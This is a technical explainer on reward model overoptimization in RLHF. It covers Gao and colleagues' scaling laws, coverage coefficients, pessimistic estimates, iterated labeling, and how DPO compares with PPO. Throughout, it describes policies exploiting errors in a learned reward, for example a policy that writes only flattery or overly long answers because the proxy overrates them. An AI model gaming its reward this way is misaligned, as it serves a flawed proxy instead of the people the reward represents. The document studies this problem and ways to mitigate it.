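Human labels are too expensive for tracking true reward at many points in many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized policies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

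They optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model, but it amounts to using a new policy whose KL divergence from the original is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose and then fell. If s is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score R well:

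- best-of-N: R = s(a − b · s)
- PPO: R = s(a − b · ln s)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods, and a larger b means an earlier and lower peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

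Under the PPO formula, the gold score peaks when ln s = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 0.33 and b = 0.10, it peaks at 1.0 when the policy is 99 nats from its start, and falls to 0.6 by 400 nats. Reducing b to 0.09 moves the peak to 207 nats and raises it to 1.3, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more optimization.

One prompt in the best-of-N runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its source of labels, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it does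 not measure any difference between those labels and what people want.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For PPO, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count.

More data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted held-out labels barely better than chance. Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out labels. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through them, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

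The researchers tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score but gained less from optimization.

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize, since some changes to a policy increase it without affecting the gold or proxy score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO's gold score peaked higher.

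In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so a developer could have achieved the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. InstructGPT's human ratings were poor with no penalty and best with a small one, which fits this finding because those runs could have stopped at different points on one curve. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warned that these findings might depend heavily on PPO's settings.

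### Later measurements

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4, instead of a gold score. The PPO formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, which has the same form as the best-of-N formula, fit about as well as the PPO formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any particular equation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

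The missing formula for data size is the subject of work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. A dataset of n comparisons contains at most 2n different responses. Even someone who knew which of them was best could gain only about σ√(2 ln 2n) over an average response, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. Staying within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy imposes another limit, σ√(2K). Together these give

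gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pn)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The researchers also constructed datasets for which an optimized policy comes within a constant factor of this limit. The formula suggests letting K grow in proportion to ln(pn). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. A line in ln n explained 99.0%, too close to separate it from √(ln n) using that proxy alone. Results from the larger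 proxies favored √(ln n). The fits were slightly worse with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

If the gain is proportional to √(ln n), doubling it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the rule is less precise than this calculation suggests, but the returns clearly diminish. Each prompt had 300 comparisons throughout, so the experiment measures the value of adding prompts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a method that reweights sampled responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty, rather than training a policy with PPO.

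### Why the fitted reward fails

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to produce the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score rises on average by half a point for every point of proxy score.

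Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the data, the proxy may learn that length is always good. Optimization then pushes the policy towards answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. The researchers had seen policies produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

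Training the policy amplifies the effect of errors in the learned reward r̂ because it selects for responses with high r̂, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because r̂ overrates it. These errors tend to be largest for responses that are rare in the data. Huang and colleagues, in their critique of the KL penalty, distinguish this overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. The dataset doesn't contain every possible response, so the learner can't use it to check what would happen if the policy switched to a missing one.

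### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. For a policy π it is

C^π = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

averaged over prompts and over responses drawn from π. In the moon-landing example, the reference policy writes a list of further requests 70% of the time, a vague explanation 20% and a clear explanation 10%. Suppose that one time in 10,000 it instead writes a line of flattery with no explanation, which has a true reward of 0, like the list.

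| Policy | C^π |
|---|---|
| The reference policy | 1 |
| The optimal policy at β = 1 | 1.9 |
| Always the clear explanation | 10 |
| Always flattery | 10,000 |

In 10,000 comparisons for this prompt, flattery appears in only about two pairs. If it appears in exactly two, it has about a 17% chance of winning both. If it wins both and each response has its own reward, the fit gives flattery the highest reward allowed because no labeler rejected it, so a policy that maximizes r̂ will write only flattery.

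A learner needs good data about the clear explanation to match the policy that always writes it. If the learner only maximizes r̂, it also needs enough data about every other response to ensure that r̂ doesn't overrate any of them. Huang and colleagues explain that the amount of data needed typically scales with C^π for the comparison policy (10 here) if the learner handles uncertainty well, and with the largest C^π of any policy (10,000 here) if it doesn't.

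Covering every policy is unrealistic for language models because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Even a good policy can have an enormous coefficient if it always writes the same text. For the earlier 100-token response, with a reference probability of 0.5 per token, C^π is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Covering a kind of response is much easier than covering one exact wording. If the reference policy writes a good response 10% of the time, a policy that writes only good responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, has a coefficient of 10 however long they are.

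A guarantee that depends only on the comparison policy's coverage also limits how much worse the model can get during training. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so with a reasonable amount of data the learned policy can't be much worse than the model from which training started. Theorists therefore ask whether overoptimization happens because the data lack the necessary information or because the usual method uses the data badly.

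### The four-action example

Zhu and colleagues showed that the method can be at fault, again for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. With d features and n comparisons, and leaving out a small stabilizing term, their error bound for the fitted reward says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs ≤ c · (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The constant c grows exponentially with the largest reward gap allowed. The error can still be large on pairs that differ in ways the comparisons barely covered.

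Zhu and colleagues use this in an example with four actions. They give only feature vectors, but the first feature can stand for writing in verse and the second for including an example. The true weights are −1 for verse and 0.1 for including an example. A third feature is zero for all four responses, so it doesn't affect their rewards.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Typical fitted reward if verse wins its one test |
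|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse with an example | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| Verse without one | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n | 1.36 |
| Prose without one | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prose with an example | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

People compare the two verse responses with each other n − 1 times, and compare verse without an example to prose without an example once. As n grows, the repeated comparisons measure the value of an example more accurately, but only the single comparison gives any information about the value of verse.

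Prose should win that comparison, but verse wins with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When verse wins, the fit gives it as large a positive weight as the limits allow, about 1.36 when n is large. A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, then writes verse with an example. That response's true reward is 1.0 below that of the best response, prose with an example, so the expected loss is about 0.27 for large n. The theorem guarantees only a loss of at least 0.1, for every n above 1, because its proof uses looser estimates.

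More data doesn't help because every additional comparison compares the same pair. If a fixed share of the comparisons tested verse against prose, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly. The example shows only that adding comparisons doesn't help if none of them address the uncertain question, not that greedy policies always fail.

It also shows that a response's frequency in the data can be misleading. Nearly every comparison includes verse responses, but the data do not show whether verse is better than prose. Although prose with an example never appears, the data accurately show that it beats prose without one, because an example adds the same amount to prose as to verse.

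Zhu and colleagues link this failure to Gao and colleagues' results, but the link is loose because the causes differ. The failure here comes from an unlucky label. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave labels with no random noise, and their proxies went wrong because they were small or had too little data to generalize correctly. In both cases, the policy exploits errors that the comparisons did not correct.

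### The pessimistic estimate

Pessimism means scoring a policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues first use their error bound to define a region of plausible weights around the fitted ones. They then score each policy using the weights in that region that are worst for it. For linear rewards, the score has an exact formula:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

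Here θ̂ contains the fitted weights, φ_π is the policy's average features, and v is a reference point, which is needed because only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared responses differed along each feature. The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that is large when the policy depends on features that were barely tested in the comparisons. The factor f shrinks as 1/√n.

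The example uses prose without an example as the reference point, so its score is exactly 0. If f = q/√n, the other responses have the following penalties.

| Response | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Verse with an example | About q |
| Verse without one | q |
| Prose with an example | About q/√n |

The penalty for verse stays the same as n grows because only one comparison tests it. As long as the region contains the true weights, the pessimistic score of verse with an example can't exceed its true reward of −0.9. The policy therefore never chooses verse, even when verse won its comparison. With little data it may choose prose without an example, which lowers the reward by only 0.1. Once q/√n falls well below 0.1, it chooses the best response.

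To see why this works in general, let π̂ be the policy that maximizes some estimate Ĵ, and π_c the policy it should match. With J and Ĵ measured from the same reference point,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last bracket is the amount by which the estimate overrates the chosen policy. With the ordinary estimate, it can be large because training favors policies that the estimate overrates. With the pessimistic estimate, it can't be positive as long as the true weights lie in the region. That leaves only the first bracket, which depends on how well the data cover π_c.

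The gap to the best policy is then at most a constant times √(d/n) times a measure of how well the comparisons cover that policy's features. Zhu and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. In the four-action example, the gap shrinks as 1/√n, while the greedy policy's expected loss never disappears.

Xiong and colleagues extended pessimism to the objective with a KL penalty and analysed two versions. The first penalizes a policy for the uncertainty in its average features and has the tighter guarantee. If that uncertainty is measured relative to the reference policy's average features, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy under that objective, however poor the data. The second subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward. Its guarantee is weaker because uncertainties in opposite directions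 can't cancel, but developers can use the adjusted reward directly in PPO.

### Difficulties with neural networks

Both versions require an estimate of how uncertain r̂ is, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. For a linear reward, Σ has one row and one column per feature. InstructGPT's reward model has 6 billion trainable parameters, so the corresponding matrix would have 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. The formula for the worst plausible reward also doesn't apply to neural networks, so a developer would have to search for the worst reward model consistent with the data every time the policy changed.

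The theory is also weaker. Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows and that depends on how sharply the reward function curves as its parameters change. They left open whether a better bound is possible.

A developer could freeze the network and treat its last layer as a linear model, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true reward were a weighted sum of the frozen features. Huang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models is measuring uncertainty in the reward and turning it into something a policy can use. Their method avoids measuring that uncertainty directly by using a penalty based on χ² divergence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty is already a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near familiar responses, but Huang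 and colleagues argue that it is too weak.

A cruder approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If the models score an unusual response differently, the lowest score gives a conservative estimate. This offers little protection if all the models make the same error, which is likely when they share a pretrained model and a dataset.

### Collecting new comparisons

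A developer can also reduce the uncertainty by asking people about the responses the policy now writes. In the four-action example, 100 comparisons of verse with prose would be enough, because the chance that verse would win at least half of them is less than one in a million.

Xiong and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons using the latest model as standard practice for Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2, whose developers typically did so every week. Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

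Each round of the algorithm that Xiong and colleagues propose fits a reward to all the comparisons so far, then finds the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty, which is always measured against the original model. This main policy generates one response to each prompt, and a second policy generates another. People then compare the two. If the data already have good coverage, the second policy can be the reference policy. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses one whose responses differ from the main policy's in the ways the data leave most uncertain, with a limit on how far the two policies may diverge. The second policy's responses can be poor, because they are meant to provide information.

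Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each round of optimization. If a policy covers the same total distance s in k equal rounds instead of one, the formula gives a gold score higher by b · s · ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers had not tested these assumptions.

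Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected labels for the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and ran PPO. After the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start. With four rounds, and each policy restarted from the SFT model, scores stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

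The distances also show that a KL budget means little unless the optimization method is known. For 1,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests a budget of about 7 nats, but PPO caused a collapse only after about 200 nats. As Gao and colleagues found, PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same effect.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Proxies trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, despite having no more data, so the source of the responses evidently mattered, not just the amount of data.

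Restarting each policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had overoptimized in an early round usually failed to recover, even with a better proxy. They also tried taking the lowest score from all the proxies trained so far. With the larger proxies, by the fourth round this did nearly as well as pooling the data, but it required running several reward models at once during PPO.

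Pooling requires more computation because the reward model's training set grows every round. Over four rounds, the reward models process ten rounds' worth of comparisons instead of four. For large models, collecting labels is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues call continued collection costly and impractical in many settings. The next round of training also can't start until labelers have judged the new batch.

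## Direct preference optimization compared with the full pipeline

New rounds of labeling make the pipeline slower and more expensive. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead simplifies it by using only the stored comparisons and removing both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same objective that PPO maximizes. The two methods are equivalent only under conditions that real training doesn't meet, although several researchers later described them as equivalent.

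### From the optimal policy to a loss

With a KL penalty, every reward function r has an optimal policy, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The full pipeline fits a reward and then searches for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x).

Any policy therefore defines a reward for which it is optimal. Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β · ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, which leaves the margin

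m = β · ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Putting this margin into the reward model's loss, in place of the difference between two scores, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ ln σ(m), summed over all pairs in D.

The policy is now the only network in training, and β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] serves as its implicit reward.

In the moon-landing example, the reference policy writes the clear explanation with probability 0.1 and the vague one with probability 0.2. Suppose a labeler prefers the clear one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training raises the probability of the clear explanation to 0.2 and lowers that of the vague one to 0.1, then at β = 1 the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.386. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.8, and the loss is 0.223. At β = 0.1, the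 same change gives a margin of 0.139 and a loss of 0.626, so the policy has to move further from the reference policy to fit the same label.

Each update raises ln π(y_w|x) and lowers ln π(y_l|x), weighted by β · (1 − σ(m)). At β = 1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over the change just described, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

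In the earlier example, with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the list, the vague explanation and the clear explanation probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. Their implicit rewards are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Each is 0.68 below the true reward of 0, 1 or 2, and this difference is ln Z(x), the constant that cancels in comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from some implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can't determine that amount, so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

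### When the two methods give the same policy

Both methods minimize the same loss on the same comparisons, but the full pipeline searches over reward models and direct preference optimization searches over policies. For them to agree, the policy network must be able to represent the optimal policy for every reward that the reward model can represent, and no other policies. Both methods must also reach their exact optimum. Finally, the comparisons must determine the reward gap between any two responses, because otherwise several rewards fit equally well and the two methods can arrive at different ones.

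Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, note that the derivation of the DPO loss assumes a policy class containing the optimal policy for every bounded reward. This is a strong assumption for networks of limited size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, so its policy and reward classes were not guaranteed to match. PPO also ends far from the exact optimum when β is small, and no dataset determines the reward of every possible text.

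Nika and colleagues compared the two methods' errors in a simple setting where the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on d_P features. Apart from the term from the KL penalty, the pipeline's error in true reward is of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn), where n is the number of preference comparisons. With the β they recommend for DPO, its error becomes of order √(d_P/n). If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO therefore needs about 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

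The pipeline thus has an advantage when judging a response is simpler than writing one. It can lose this advantage when the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, because its error then includes a constant term that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding term is multiplied by β, so a developer can shrink it by lowering β as the dataset grows.

Some criticisms of DPO apply equally to the full pipeline. Hu, Kong and colleagues (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025) proved that losses of DPO's type can't improve a policy where the reference policy is poor without making it worse where the reference policy was already optimal. Suppose 60% of people prefer a formal reply, and the ideal policy and the reference policy both write one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.41, so at β = 1 the policy that minimizes DPO's loss multiplies the reference policy's odds of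 1.5 by another 1.5 and writes formal replies 69% of the time. PPO would do the same if it reached its optimum, because the problem is in the objective the two methods share. Hu and colleagues replace that objective with one that doesn't use an implicit reward.

### Responses missing from the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which the methods differ. The reference policy writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy minimizes the DPO loss if it never writes the second response, so it can write the first 10% of the time and the third 90%. The pipeline's optimal policy can't write the third response at all, because it multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the third response's reference probability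 is zero. Xu and colleagues proved that every policy the pipeline can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be found by the pipeline.

The example works only if the first response is certain to win, which requires an infinite reward gap under Bradley-Terry. Song and colleagues removed this weakness by keeping the true rewards bounded, and they assumed that DPO's implicit rewards are almost correct for every response the reference policy generates.

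Suppose the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the first response with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, but DPO's implicit reward for each is too low by 0.1. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), to 0.66 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.10 goes to a third response, which the reference policy never writes. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, and the penalized reward is minus infinity. The DPO loss does not increase, because equal errors in the two implicit rewards cancel. At β = 0.02, an error of 0.01 would move 39% of the probability to the third response.

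A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence from the reference policy is finite. The more practical result concerns coverage, which Song and colleagues measure by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) instead of the average. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses, the loss of penalized reward is at most of order

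- C_all · √ε for DPO, where C_all is the largest ratio for any policy at all
- C_ball · √ε for the pipeline, where C_ball is the largest ratio for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy

C_ball can't exceed C_all and may be much smaller. If the reference policy writes a line of flattery once in 10,000 responses, C_all is at least 10,000, because it covers a policy that always writes that line. That policy is 9.2 nats from the reference policy, so a KL ball with a smaller radius excludes it. PPO samples from the current policy and penalizes any response that has become much more common than it was under the reference policy, while DPO computes its loss only on the stored responses.

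The separation also depends on Song and colleagues' assumption, made only for the pipeline, that the learned reward stays between −R′ and R′. Without this bound, the reward model could give the third response an enormous score, and PPO would fail too. They defend the difference on practical grounds, since developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores, while a ratio of probabilities has no natural limit.

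Even with this assumption, the guarantee for the pipeline is weak when β is small. The KL ball has a radius of 2R′/β, which is 100 nats when R′ = 1 and β = 0.02. A ball that large includes a policy that always writes the same text, even if the reference probability of that text is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In practice, early stopping probably protects PPO more than this theorem does.

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from the current policy's responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network, though it must generate text during training. The researchers tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones.

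| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results on general chat were less clear. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that their theory doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage. One explanation they suggest is that a separate reward model generalizes better. Huang and colleagues' χPO addresses the same problem by changing DPO's penalty,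 without sampling new responses.

### Why both probabilities can fall

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't require the preferred response to become more probable. The margin also grows if both responses become less probable and the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The table uses the earlier pair, in which a labeler preferred the clear explanation to the vague one, with β = 1.

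| Policy | Clear | Vague | List | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.40 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.182 | 0.12 |

The last policy has the lowest loss and the lowest reward because it writes the list almost every time. Enough comparisons between the list and either explanation would correct this, but responses missing from the dataset have no comparisons to correct how often the policy writes them.

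Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute part of the fall to the way DPO restrains the policy. At the start of training, the DPO loss acts like a reward for a larger margin plus a penalty on the margin's square. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty would match that of a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. With stored pairs from the reference policy, the match is good only while the current policy stays close to the reference. As the policy moves away, an extra term grows in proportion to KL(π_ref ‖ π). It lowers the probabilities of both stored responses and so shifts probability to texts that nobody has compared.

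Their correction gives more weight to response pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate than the reference policy was, and caps the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate. In their experiments, it reduced overoptimization, especially at small β, and required no new responses.

Whether falling probabilities are harmful depends on how good the two responses are. A model should imitate both if both are good and avoid both if both are bad, but Viano and colleagues observe that a preference label doesn't distinguish these cases. Their method, RDPO, uses an estimate of how much better the preferred response is and subtracts a multiple of this gap from the margin inside the DPO loss, so pairs with a larger gap need a larger margin. They proved that RDPO learns faster than DPO when these estimates are accurate. RDPO also had a higher average win rate than DPO on two chat benchmarks,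 across three reference models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Both probabilities can also fall because the model has generalized correctly. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three explanations contain heavy jargon, some jargon and no jargon, with true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The reference policy writes each a third of the time, but the dataset contains only the first two. A model that treats plainness as a single feature can extrapolate from these two and rate the jargon-free explanation higher still. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the jargon-free explanation 99% of the time, so both responses in the dataset become less likely.

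This works only if the model has learned a feature that carries over to new responses. Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 responses that shared no features, and half of them were missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

### Early comparisons with PPO

The first experiments favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's own scores. They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose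 DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had been trained on, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

These results depend on how well the researchers tuned PPO. On a dialogue task, they couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature that let a publicly available PPO model beat a 2.8-billion-parameter pretrained model, which suggests a poor training run more than a limit of the method. Xu and colleagues argued that weak implementations explained PPO's poor results on academic benchmarks. They found that PPO did much better with normalized advantages, large batches and a reference policy slowly updated as a moving average of the trained one. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming contests and used models of up to 34 billion parameters.

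They also found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the stored responses and the model's own. However, PPO doesn't always outperform DPO. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 tests of reward models, PPO only roughly matched a comparable DPO model, even with good reward models.

### New responses and explicit reward models

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their use of a value network and the source of their responses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied only the source. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger margins. The offline version trained on stored responses, and the online version trained on responses generated by the current policy and ranked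 by a preference model.

On all four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online version reached a higher peak win rate according to a separate "gold" preference model. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning doesn't explain the result.

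The gap is puzzling because the online version's preference model had learned only from the same stored comparisons. Tang and colleagues concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data could explain the gap by itself. Larger policies didn't close it. The offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but wrote worse responses. Using stored responses similar to those of the starting policy was the change that reliably helped.

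This finding is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the two papers use "coverage" to mean different things. Tang and colleagues asked whether the online version benefits from training on a more varied set of responses. Song and colleagues' theorem concerns what can happen to responses that the reference policy rarely generates when nothing penalizes the policy being trained for generating them. Still, Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a more varied dataset won't be enough to fix DPO.

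*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) proposes that the separate reward model is part of the answer. The paper compares ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, which first fits a reward model to the stored comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. The fitted reward model and the policy started from the same supervised model and used the same data. The policies had 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human judgement.

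The separate reward model predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. The researchers attribute this to the implicit reward being too flexible. A separate reward model adds a single output to the shared network, while the implicit reward sums log-probability ratios over all the tokens in a response, using an output layer that covers the whole vocabulary. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the implicit reward could memorize the meaningless labels.

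They then tried to give DPO the benefit of a separate reward model without generating new responses. Their method, DP3O, replaces the label on each stored pair with a blend of the label and the reward model's predicted probability. If that prediction is 0.7, training no longer pushes the policy toward certainty about the pair. The table shows results for the larger policy. Each win rate is the average of its win rates against the supervised model's responses and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

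| Method | Win rate | Win rate with 30% of labels flipped | Win rate with 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

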